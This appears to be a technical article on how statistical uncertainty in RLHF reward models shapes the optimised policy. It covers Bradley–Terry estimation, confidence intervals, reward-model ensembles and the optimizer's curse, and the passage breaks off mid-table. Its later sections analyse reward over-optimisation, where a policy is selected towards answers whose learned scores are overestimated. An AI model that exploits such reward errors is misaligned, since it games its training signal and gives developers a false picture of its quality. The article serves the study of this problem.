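# Statistical uncertainty in RLHF reward models and its effect on the optimised policy

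## How does RLHF turn human comparisons into a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers in pairs, a statistical model converts their choices into a numerical score (the reward), and a training algorithm changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers developed the method in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and soon applied it to writing summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) then extended it to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Human raters preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

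Nobody observes the true reward r(x, y), the quality of answer y to prompt x, so training uses an estimate r̂(x, y) based on a finite number n of comparisons by people who make mistakes and disagree with one another. Training the policy to increase r̂ also favours answers that r̂ overrates, so errors that would be tolerable if r̂ were only used to grade answers can seriously degrade the policy.

### From a label to a score

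RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. A language model gives a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and this distribution is called a policy, written π. The starting model is the reference policy, π_ref.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) follows one comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many chatbots. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers GPT-4's answer. The comparison records only that preference, which is one bit of information. It doesn't record how much better the person thought the answer was, or whether the reason could have been the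 name, the caveat or just the fuller reply.

To train InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but many of those pairs share an answer. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together as one training item. The number of pairs can therefore overstate how much information the data contain.

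The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer outputs a single number, r̂(x, y), instead of probabilities for the next word. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. *OR Else*, a 2026 paper on policy optimisation, used a smaller one. It froze a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and trained only a scoring head of about a million parameters on 8,000 pairs.

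To fit these numbers to choices, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the log-odds of the choice. Write y⁺ for the answer that the person chose and y⁻ for the other. The maximum-likelihood estimate r̂ is then the reward function that maximises

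(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)),

that is, the one under which the observed choices are most probable. With the South African pair as the only data, this expression keeps growing as the gap between the two answers grows, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Finite estimates come from other comparisons that pull the opposite way, from parameters that many prompts share, and from stopping the training early.

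### Only differences count

If we add to every reward a quantity f(x) that depends only on the prompt, the reward differences within each prompt stay the same, so the choice probabilities and the likelihood don't change either. No amount of within-prompt comparison data can therefore distinguish r(x, y) from r(x, y) + f(x). For example, such data cannot show whether a good answer to a legal question is worth more than a good answer about cooking. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the free constant by convention, shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

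Unlike the zero point, the unit of the scale is not arbitrary, because the model ties it to log-odds. A gap of 4 between two answers to the same prompt predicts that the higher-scoring answer will be preferred about 98% of the time, but a score of 4 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether its stated probabilities match observed frequencies) and its downstream behaviour, rather than by its raw scores. Uncertainty estimates call for the same caution, because an interval around a single score depends partly on the convention for zero, whereas an interval around a difference describes a quantity that the comparisons can help estimate.

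A simple version makes the statistics familiar. Suppose the reward is linear, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of features and η a list of weights to estimate. The features could be the language model's internal summary of the prompt and answer, which for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA is 4,096 numbers long. Then

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = η·[φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)],

and maximising the likelihood is logistic regression on the feature differences, with no intercept. A feature that depends only on the prompt has a difference of zero and drops out.

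A simplified reward model might score the answers in the South African pair on just two features, whether the name is right and whether there is a caveat. GPT-4's answer has both and Flan's has neither, so the difference is (1, 1) and the comparison gives information only about the sum of the two weights. Putting all the weight on the caveat fits the comparison as well as putting it all on the name. Separating the two weights requires a pair whose answers differ in only one feature, or at least differ in the two features in another proportion. More pairs with the same difference would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not show how to divide it between the features.

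### From a score to a policy

The second stage looks for a policy with high estimated reward that stays near the reference policy. Its objective is to maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with the average taken over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over those answers. It measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved, and the weight β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate.

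The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call this solution π̂ and rewrite the objective for a single prompt as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π̂). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π̂. An added f(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the part of the reward that comparisons cannot identify has no effect on the policy either.

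Suppose the reference policy gives the two answers about South Africa equal probability and their r̂ scores differ by 1. At β = 1 the optimised policy favours the higher-scoring answer by odds of 2.7 to 1, and at β = 0.1 by about 22,000 to 1. The same exponential applies to errors in r̂, so at β = 0.1 an error of 0.2 in the difference between the scores changes the odds by a factor of 7.4.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is impossible to compute in practice, so developers approximate the solution by reinforcement learning. The classic algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples answers, scores them with r̂ minus the KL penalty, and shifts probability towards the better-scoring ones in limited steps. Ouyang and colleagues added their KL penalty to reduce over-optimisation, in which further training raises the estimated reward while the true reward stalls or falls.

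Best-of-N sampling also uses r̂, but without training the policy. It draws N answers from the policy and returns the one with the highest r̂. With N = 1, this is the same as sampling from the policy, and a larger N applies more selection. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses similar selection for software agents that need to repair harm on a computer. A language model proposes several recovery plans, and a reward model fitted to human preference pairs selects the one with the highest score.

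Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison. What remains can go straight into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, and DPO adjusts the policy to maximise

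(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(β log[π(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ)] − β log[π(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ)]).

In DPO, the log-ratio replaces the reward. The likelihood and the n comparisons are the same, so DPO has the same estimation problem, though its results can be better or worse than those from an explicit reward model. Liu and colleagues judge that the explicit model can do better when comparisons are scarce or the assumed preference model is wrong, and that DPO suits cases where the policy can represent people's preferences well.

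### Four ways for the score to be wrong

Statistical methods handle limited data better than the other sources of uncertainty. If every correct answer in the comparisons also contains a caveat, r̂ may reward caveats, and a few well-chosen pairs would correct it. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring reward uncertainty, uses the standard term "epistemic uncertainty" for the uncertainty that arises because a finite dataset has to represent the enormous range of possible text.

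Labels are also random, since the same person may choose differently when shown the same two summaries on another day. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this. When the rewards of two answers differ by 1, a labeller has a 27% chance of choosing the worse one. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce this randomness, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, but it does average out its effect on the estimated reward r̂.

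Raters who disagree with each other can produce the same data as raters who are indifferent. Suppose half of all raters prefer the bare name of the president, with a reward gap of 3, and the other half prefer the name with a caveat by the same gap. A single reward function fitted to everyone would put the gap at 0. More labels from the same people would make that estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't match any rater's preference.

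The Bradley–Terry model may also be misspecified, meaning that its form is wrong. It assumes that log-odds add up, so if 73% of choices favour A over B and 73% favour B over C, then 88% must favour A over C. Real raters might split evenly on A and C, perhaps because that pairing draws attention to a flaw they had overlooked. No set of scores fits all three results, however many comparisons are collected.

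These sources are hard to tell apart in ordinary accuracy figures. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training set with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers outside it with 69.6%. The drop of about three points suggests that some of what the models learned was specific to the labellers who supplied the data. It is less clear how close 72.4% is to the best possible accuracy. If labels on a pair are independent draws and both figures refer to similar pairs, 72.6% agreement puts that limit somewhere between 72.6% and about 84%. The low end applies if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the high end applies if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. The reward models could therefore have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it. An 84–16 split could also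 mean either that every labeller is slightly inconsistent or that the same sixth of labellers consistently prefers something else.

### Learned rewards in 2026

Developers often no longer need a learned reward when a program can check the answer. A script can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, because a program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a policy can exploit flaws in a learned score. The guide acknowledges that programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness.

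The Chinese developer DeepSeek ran into that limit with its reasoning model R1. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that a version trained only on rule-based rewards mixed languages in its answers, and that DeepSeek added fine-tuning and preference-based learning in later stages to fix this. Many developers now address the limit with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model scores one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the model doing the scoring.

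AI companies still collect human comparisons. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training data for its Gemini models, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. Neither statement shows that the company fits a scalar reward to those preferences. In research datasets, the label often comes from another language model, according to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026).

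Some recent work also changes the reward model itself. For tasks that no program can check, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a generative reward model, which reasons in text before it outputs its confidence that an answer beats a fixed reference answer. This model is trained on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one above. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models and has the policy grade answers itself using rubrics. The policy still learns to grade partly from a minimal set of human annotations, so each human judgement has to generalise further than before.

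## How precisely do the comparisons determine the reward?

Suppose people compare answers A and B to the same prompt 100 times and prefer A 70 times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the maximum-likelihood estimate of r(A) − r(B) is the observed log-odds, log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Its standard error, the typical size of the error if the experiment were repeated many times, is 1/√(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.22. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.42 to 1.27, which corresponds to between 60% and 78% of people preferring A.

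Only four people compare B with a third answer, C, and three of them prefer B. The estimated gap, log 3 ≈ 1.10, is larger than the gap between A and B, but its standard error is 1/√(4 × 0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 1.15. Nobody has compared A with C, so the model estimates that gap by adding the other two, which gives 0.85 + 1.10 = 1.95. The variances (squared standard errors) add too, so the standard error of the gap between A and C is about 1.2 and the interval runs from −0.36 to 4.25. People might therefore prefer A to C anywhere from 41% to 99% of the time. Another 100 comparisons of A with B would hardly reduce this standard error. Bringing the comparisons of B with C up to 100, with B still winning three quarters of them, would cut it to 0.32.

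Even that wide interval overstates how precisely the data determine the reward gap, because it relies on a normal approximation that is poor for four comparisons. If B's true chance of winning is 75%, B wins all four about 32% of the time, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite.

### The information in one comparison

The standard error of the estimated gap depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, because the flatter the peak, the more values of the gap fit the data almost equally well. Each comparison at a gap of z adds σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), its Fisher information, to the curvature. The variance of the estimate is roughly one divided by the total curvature.

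A comparison gives the most information about the reward gap between two answers, 0.25, when they are equally good. This falls to 0.045 at a gap of 3 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 400 comparisons when the answers are equally good, about 2,200 at a gap of 3, and about 15,000 at a gap of 5. A few lopsided votes are enough to show which answer is better, but they give a poor estimate of how much better. RLHF uses the size of the gap as well as its sign, because the optimised policy depends on the exponential of r̂/β.

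Preference datasets seldom repeat a pair even ten times. Any precision has to come from parameters that many pairs share, and the linear reward r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y) shows how this works. A comparison whose answers differ by Δφ in their features contributes the matrix

σ(1 − σ) · Δφ Δφᵀ,

where σ is the probability of preferring one of the two answers. This matrix has information about a single combination of the weights, the one along Δφ, and none about combinations at right angles to it. Call the sum over all n comparisons J. For large n, the estimate η̂ is approximately normal around the true weights, with covariance J⁻¹. The estimated reward difference between two answers whose features differ by v then has standard error

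√(vᵀ J⁻¹ v).

Pairs like the South African one, in which one answer has both the correct name and the caveat and the other has neither, give information only about the sum of the two weights. With 100 of them, at 0.2 units of information each, the standard error of the sum is 0.22, but J has no inverse and the standard error of the difference between the weights is infinite. Adding four comparisons in which the answers differ only in the name leaves the standard error of the sum at 0.22 and brings that of the difference down to 2.25. The difference determines whether a correct name without the caveat scores higher than a wrong name with it, so the uncertainty on that question is about ten times the uncertainty on the sum.

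The chain from A to C follows from the same formula if each answer gets its own feature. The answers then form a graph in which comparisons are the links. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that the data determine all the rewards, up to a common constant, when this graph is connected. In language-model data the graph is far from connected, because each prompt has its own few answers and no comparison links them to the answers for any other prompt. Answers to different prompts are therefore related only through the features they share.

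### A guarantee for finite data

The normal approximation becomes accurate only as n grows. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that holds at any n, provided that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is linear in d fixed features. They also need limits on size: no feature vector is longer than L, and the weight vector is no longer than B. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

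‖η̂ − η‖_(M + λI) ≤ C √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ],

where M = (1/n) Σᵢ Δφᵢ Δφᵢᵀ, γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), I is the identity matrix and C is an unspecified constant.

The left-hand side measures the error in a norm weighted by the data, ‖u‖_M = √(uᵀMu). Leaving λ aside, its square is the mean squared error in the estimated gap over the pairs in the dataset. The bound therefore limits the typical error on pairs that people have compared. If no pair tests a particular combination of weights, an error in that combination enters the norm only through the λ term. The bound then allows an error of order B, which is no better than the limit assumed at the outset.

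On the right, d is the number of weights to estimate, and the squared error grows in proportion to it. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes relatively few extra comparisons, because it adds only about 4 to a d that could be 4,096.

The troublesome term is γ, which equals σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) at z = LB, where LB is the largest reward the assumptions allow. It measures the information in one comparison when two rewards differ by LB, and for large LB it shrinks by a factor of about e each time LB increases by 1. Because the bound contains γ squared, raising LB from 3 to 5 multiplies the data requirement by about 46. The true dependence might be steeper, since two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB, and the paper's theorem on split rankings has 2LB in the corresponding place.

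The bound covers the worst case, in which every comparison is as lopsided as the assumptions permit. Even then, the large-sample calculation gives a squared error proportional to 1/γ rather than 1/γ². If most comparisons are between answers of similar quality, γ hardly matters, and the large-sample formula gives a typical error of 2√(d/n) on the compared pairs. With 4,096 features, a typical error of 0.1 still takes about 1.6 million comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text usually lie near a lower-dimensional surface, which would reduce the effective d but leave directions off that surface almost untested.

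For a new pair of answers whose features differ by v, the bound on the error is the right-hand side times √(vᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹v). This multiplier measures coverage, and in the two-feature example it is about 1 for the sum of the weights and about 10 for their difference. The paper uses it to build pessimistic policies, which score answers by a low plausible value of their reward. The lemma shows how the error scales with d, n and coverage, but it does not give a numerical interval for a score because C is unknown.

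### Rankings and ratings

Rankings like those of InstructGPT's labellers are usually modelled with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks an answer as the best with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's reward, then picks the best of those left in the same way, and so on. A developer can maximise the likelihood of the whole ranking, or split a ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model to those, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

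Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true reward, and that the full-ranking estimate has the smaller variance for large n. Their finite-sample bounds appear to favour splitting, because the bound for full rankings has an extra factor of K⁴, but they attribute this to a loose proof. In simulations with three random features, the full-ranking estimate had lower error for rankings of four answers, and the difference in error was larger for rankings of nine.

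Their variance formulas imply that splitting a ranking of nine equally good answers into pairs gives about 14% more variance than using the full likelihood, which is a modest loss. Treating the resulting 36 pairs as independent comparisons is a much worse mistake, because it makes the standard errors 1.8 times too small. One such ranking is worth about 12 independent comparisons under the full likelihood and about 11 after splitting.

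Some labellers probably begin by discarding the worst answer, and rankings made that way do not follow the Plackett–Luce model. The choice probabilities for each pair can still follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which case the split estimate converges to the correct reward and the full-ranking estimate may not. This advantage seems to justify the 14% variance penalty from splitting.

Other datasets contain a numerical rating for each answer. With these, a developer can fit r̂ to the ratings with a pointwise loss, or to the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt with a pairwise loss. Earlier experiments gave mixed results on which is better. In September 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues analysed the choice for squared-error losses in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They write the average rating as f(x, y) + b(x), where the reward model can represent f but b is an arbitrary shift for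 each prompt. For example, raters might mark down every answer to a question they find dull.

Subtracting two ratings for the same prompt cancels the prompt shift b. When the reward model is one of a finite list of candidate functions, the bound for the pointwise loss includes a misspecification term that remains however much data is collected, while the bound for the pairwise loss does not. For linear rewards, though, neither loss is always better, because differencing can remove useful information along with the shift. If almost all the sampled answers to a prompt share the feature that matters, their differences reveal little about its weight, while ratings from different prompts may reveal a good deal. In a synthetic test with 200 prompts and eight answers to each, the pointwise loss gave better decisions in every run that had no prompt shift. When informative pairs were rare, the pairwise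 loss overtook it as the shift grew.

Lee and colleagues also tried both losses on language-model answers. They fitted linear scores to the internal features of Llama-3.2-3B on 800 training prompts, using ratings from three existing reward models. With 64 or more rated answers per prompt, the scores fitted with the pairwise loss selected better answers on 200 held-out prompts. At 512 answers per prompt, the pairwise loss reduced suboptimality by 9.7% to 24.0%, depending on which reward model supplied the ratings. Few projects can afford 512 human ratings per prompt, so the result is more relevant to automated labels.

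This argument does not apply to ordinary preference labels, because choosing between two answers to the same prompt already cancels the shift, and developers cannot recover the underlying ratings from the choice. The proofs also do not cover the Bradley–Terry model with logistic loss, which the paper leaves to future work.

### Confidence intervals when raters differ

The formulas above treat all raters as interchangeable. In PRISM, the dataset behind the South African example, 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback, and some were surely more careful than others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give each rater a reliability s that depends on characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. The chance of preferring y to y′ becomes

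σ( s · [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] ).

When s = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A rater with s = 0 chooses at random, and a rater with negative s tends to pick the worse answer. On closely matched pairs, a rater with s = 0.5 provides a quarter as much information as a rater with s = 1. Doubling every s and halving every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers fix the scale by giving one rater characteristic a known coefficient.

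Estimating rewards and reliabilities together is harder than logistic regression, because the likelihood may have more than one peak. The researchers alternate between small improvements to the reward weights and to the reliability weights. They prove that this converges if it starts close enough to the truth and the two sets of weights interact only weakly. After enough steps, the estimate has the same normal distribution as the maximum-likelihood estimate. The 95% interval for a reward is r̂ ± 1.96 standard errors. The standard errors are calculated from the Fisher information as before, but the information used to estimate the reliabilities is first subtracted, which widens the intervals.

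In simulations with three reward features, nominal 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value between 92% and 94% of the time with 200 or 400 comparisons, and about 95% of the time with 600. The application to PRISM is a much harder test of the theory. Its reward model has 2,048 features, taken from the language model OPT-1.3b, and about 34,000 training pairs. That is about 17 pairs per weight, compared with 67 or more in the simulations, while the theorems assume that the number of features stays fixed as the number of comparisons grows. The theorems also require independent comparisons, but the researchers made the pairs by comparing the scores that the same person gave to several answers. Some pairs therefore share an answer, which alone would make the intervals too narrow.

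For two film reviews with scores of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference was −1.138 to 1.183, and the researchers called a tie. For two replies to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, with scores of 1.445 and −0.101, the interval was 0.384 to 2.708, so the higher-scoring reply won. With intervals of this width, an answer needs estimated odds of more than 3 to 1 in its favour to count as better. Over 805 prompts, Zephyr-7B-beta had only six more wins than losses against Dolly-v2-7B.

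These intervals may be wider than necessary. The researchers add the variances of the two scores, reasoning that the answers come from different language models. But the uncertainty lies in the estimated weights, which both scores share. The formula √(vᵀJ⁻¹v) accounts for this, and most of the error cancels when two answers have similar features. The two intervals are almost equally wide although the prompts have nothing in common, which suggests that a large component of the error is shared by all answers. That component would cancel in a correctly calculated difference.

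The estimated reliabilities also need careful interpretation. Raters aged 55 to 64 scored 0.28 above their baseline group, and people unsure whether they had ever used a language model scored 0.08 below theirs. A low reliability s could mean that a rater was careless, but it could equally mean that the rater's tastes differ from the majority's, because the model assumes one reward function for everyone.

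### Ten reward models from the same data

One can also estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models on the same comparisons and measuring how much their scores differ, instead of deriving it from a formula. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) did this with ten models in *Towards Reliable Alignment*. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports the same measurement, along with further experiments on policies.

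They first trained a model based on Google's Gemma-2B on about 50,000 preference pairs from public datasets. They stopped when the loss reached 0.3, froze the network, added nine scoring layers beside the original one, and trained all ten for another half pass over the data. Each layer has 2,048 weights. The resulting reward model was typical for its size. It averaged 69.4 on the RewardBench benchmark, where comparable models scored between 64 and 75.

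Banerjee and Gopalan calculated the variance of the ten scores for the preferred answer in each test pair. The variances ranged from 3 to 14, and the median exceeded 3 on each of the four test sets, so a typical standard deviation was nearly 2. If the true scores of two answers differed by 2, 88% of people would prefer the better one. Because each model's zero point is arbitrary, they also compared the differences between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, and the models disagreed substantially on those too.

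Both papers call the ten models independently trained, but the models share every layer except the last. With the features frozen, fitting a scoring layer is logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima. Ten layers trained to completion on the same data would agree on every reward difference that the data determine. The spread in the ten models' rewards must therefore come from random starting weights and short training. The papers also name limited data as a cause, and it contributes indirectly because the weights move slowly from their starting values in directions with little data. But nobody retrained the models on a fresh sample of 50,000 comparisons, which could have shifted all ten in the same direction. So the spread is not a standard error, and it could be larger or smaller than one.

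It is still a problem for developers, who also stop training early, usually after one or two passes through the data, to avoid overfitting. Anyone who trains a single reward model this way gets one of the many that training could have produced, and can't tell which.

### Where the linear theory stops

Everything derived from J or M treats the features φ as fixed and known. But as Liu and colleagues describe in their statistical survey of RLHF, developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, so φ changes along with the last layer's weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT's reward model was trained this way, and list valid confidence bounds for slowly changing features as an open problem.

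The formulas are hard to apply to a neural network, even if one treats every weight as a parameter and approximates the reward as linear near the trained values, because there are far more weights than independent comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion weights, while rankings of nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts supply at most 264,000 independent differences, eight per prompt. The comparisons therefore contain no information about more than 99.99% of the directions in which the weights could move, and J is very far from having an inverse. Many of those directions don't affect any answer's score. Others change the scores of answers unlike those in the data, and for these answers the formula gives an infinite standard error unless one adds an assumption about how large the weights can be. The actual score of such an answer depends on the pretrained network, the random starting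 values and when training stopped. Early stopping also means that r̂ is not the maximum-likelihood estimate that the lemma describes.

A common compromise is to apply the linear formulas to the last layer of a fully trained network. This gives finite numbers, but it ignores the uncertainty in the features, which the network learned from the same comparisons. Freezing the network before fitting the last layer to the comparisons avoids that problem, and the intervals are then valid for large n if the true reward is linear in the frozen features. If people care about something those features do not record, such as whether a cited source exists, more comparisons will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

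## Why does optimising an estimated reward pick out its errors?

Suppose three answers to a prompt are equally good, and a reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 too high on average, because it belongs to the answer with the most positive error. With ten equally good answers, the highest score is 1.54 too high on average.

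*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In decision analysis, a consultant might estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A client who always follows such advice should expect the chosen projects to be worth less than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Best-of-N sampling applies the same procedure to answers, and training a policy against r̂ selects among far more answers than anyone could list.

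Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a one-line proof. Let ŷ be the answer with the highest estimated reward and y* the one with the highest true reward. Then

r̂(ŷ) − r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − r(y*) ≥ r̂(y*) − r(y*).

The first inequality holds because y* is at least as good as ŷ, and the second because ŷ scores at least as high as y*. The errors don't affect which answer is y*, so if the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the amount by which r̂ overrates the chosen answer, therefore averages zero or more. The errors don't have to be independent or have a distribution of any particular shape.

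An optimiser can overrate the answer it chooses without choosing badly. When all the answers are equally good, the disappointment is large, but no other choice would have been better. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. In their original results, the disappointment fell quickly as the options moved apart, but a simulation error had made the figures too low. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the corrected figures. At Δ = 1, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. The average disappointment falls to 0.07 only at Δ = 3.

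Errors that several answers share have a different effect. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each one's estimated reward is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If they are identical, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the selected answer's estimate is right on average. An error common to every answer to a prompt therefore does no harm in RLHF. But if the reward model overrates a feature, such as caveats, only the answers with that feature share the error, and selection favours all of them.

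### A shortfall without a decline

How much of a high score is real? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, answer this for the simplest case, in which r̂ = r + e and the error e is independent of the true reward. If both are normally distributed, the error averages zero, and μ is the average true reward, then the expected true reward of an answer with score r̂ is

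E[r | r̂] = μ + (r̂ − μ) · Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e)).

The fraction is the share of score variation due to real differences in quality. Selecting for high r̂ increases both true reward and error, in proportion to their variances.

In best-of-100, if μ is 0 and the true reward and the error each have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer scores about 3.5. Its expected true reward is half of that, so the score is about 1.8 too high. Choosing by true reward would give an answer worth 2.5 on average, so using the reward model instead loses only about 0.7.

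Raising N to 10,000 takes the chosen score to 5.4 and the true reward to 2.7. The true reward keeps rising even as the gap between it and the score widens. More noise would slow this rise but not reverse it. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, each extra point of score would still correspond to an extra 0.1 of true reward.

Training with a KL penalty gives much the same result. The optimal policy from the first section multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r̂/β). If the true reward r and the error e are independent and normal, this raises their averages by Var(r)/β and Var(e)/β. With both variances equal to 1 and β = 0.5, the average estimated reward rises by 4 and the average true reward by 2, at a KL divergence of 4 nats. Best-of-100 sampling gives nearly the same gains at 3.6 nats.

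Gao and colleagues connect this case with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call the loss caused by independent noise "regressional Goodhart", an existing term. In their experiments, described in the next section, the true reward eventually fell, so equal and independent normal errors can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline came from answers unlike the training data, where r̂ stops tracking quality. The formula can also fail when errors have heavier tails than the normal distribution, as a later section discusses.

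### When some scores are noisier than others

Reward models are least certain about answers unlike the ones that people compared. Suppose 95% of a policy's answers are of a familiar kind, with an average true reward of 0 and a scoring error of 0.5. The other 5% are unfamiliar, perhaps because they mix languages or use an odd format. They are worse on average, with a mean true reward of −1, and the scoring error is 3. The true reward has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the errors are still normal and unbiased. Integrating numerically over the distribution of the highest score gives these averages:

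| N | Score of the chosen answer | Its true reward | Chance that it is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 30 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 21% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | −0.2 | 97% |

The score rises all the way down the table, while the true reward peaks around N = 30 and then falls. At N = 1,000, the selected answer is slightly worse than one picked at random. Familiar answers rarely score above 4 because their quality and errors vary too little. Among 1,000 answers, about 50 are unfamiliar, and the most overestimated of those usually scores about 6.

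This is over-optimisation without any systematic bias in the reward model. The true reward declines only if unfamiliar answers are, on average, no better than the familiar answers they displace. In this example, it reaches its minimum at around N = 1,500 and then rises slowly, because a higher score is weak evidence of quality even among unfamiliar answers. At N = 10,000 it is still just below zero.

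Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each estimate with the expected true value given that estimate and prior knowledge. For normal errors, the formula above gives this value when applied separately to each group. A familiar answer keeps 80% of its score. An unfamiliar answer with score r̂ has an expected true reward of 0.1 r̂ − 0.9, so one that scores 6 is corrected to −0.3, below a familiar answer that scores 0. Choosing among 1,000 answers by these corrected scores raises the average true reward from −0.2 to 2.9.

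When every answer has the same prior mean and error variance, the correction shrinks all the scores alike, so the ranking doesn't change. It improves the choice only when we know which scores are noisy and which are precise. The 2.9 figure also assumes that we know both groups' means and variances exactly, which nobody does for a real reward model.

### One unlucky comparison

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which this effect never becomes negligible, however large the dataset. There is one prompt with four possible answers, and the reward is linear in three features with true weights η = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every answer, but it has a weight because the paper requires the weights to sum to zero. The paper also limits the length of the weight vector to 2.

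| Answer | Features | True reward | Estimate after the unlucky comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| y₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| y₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

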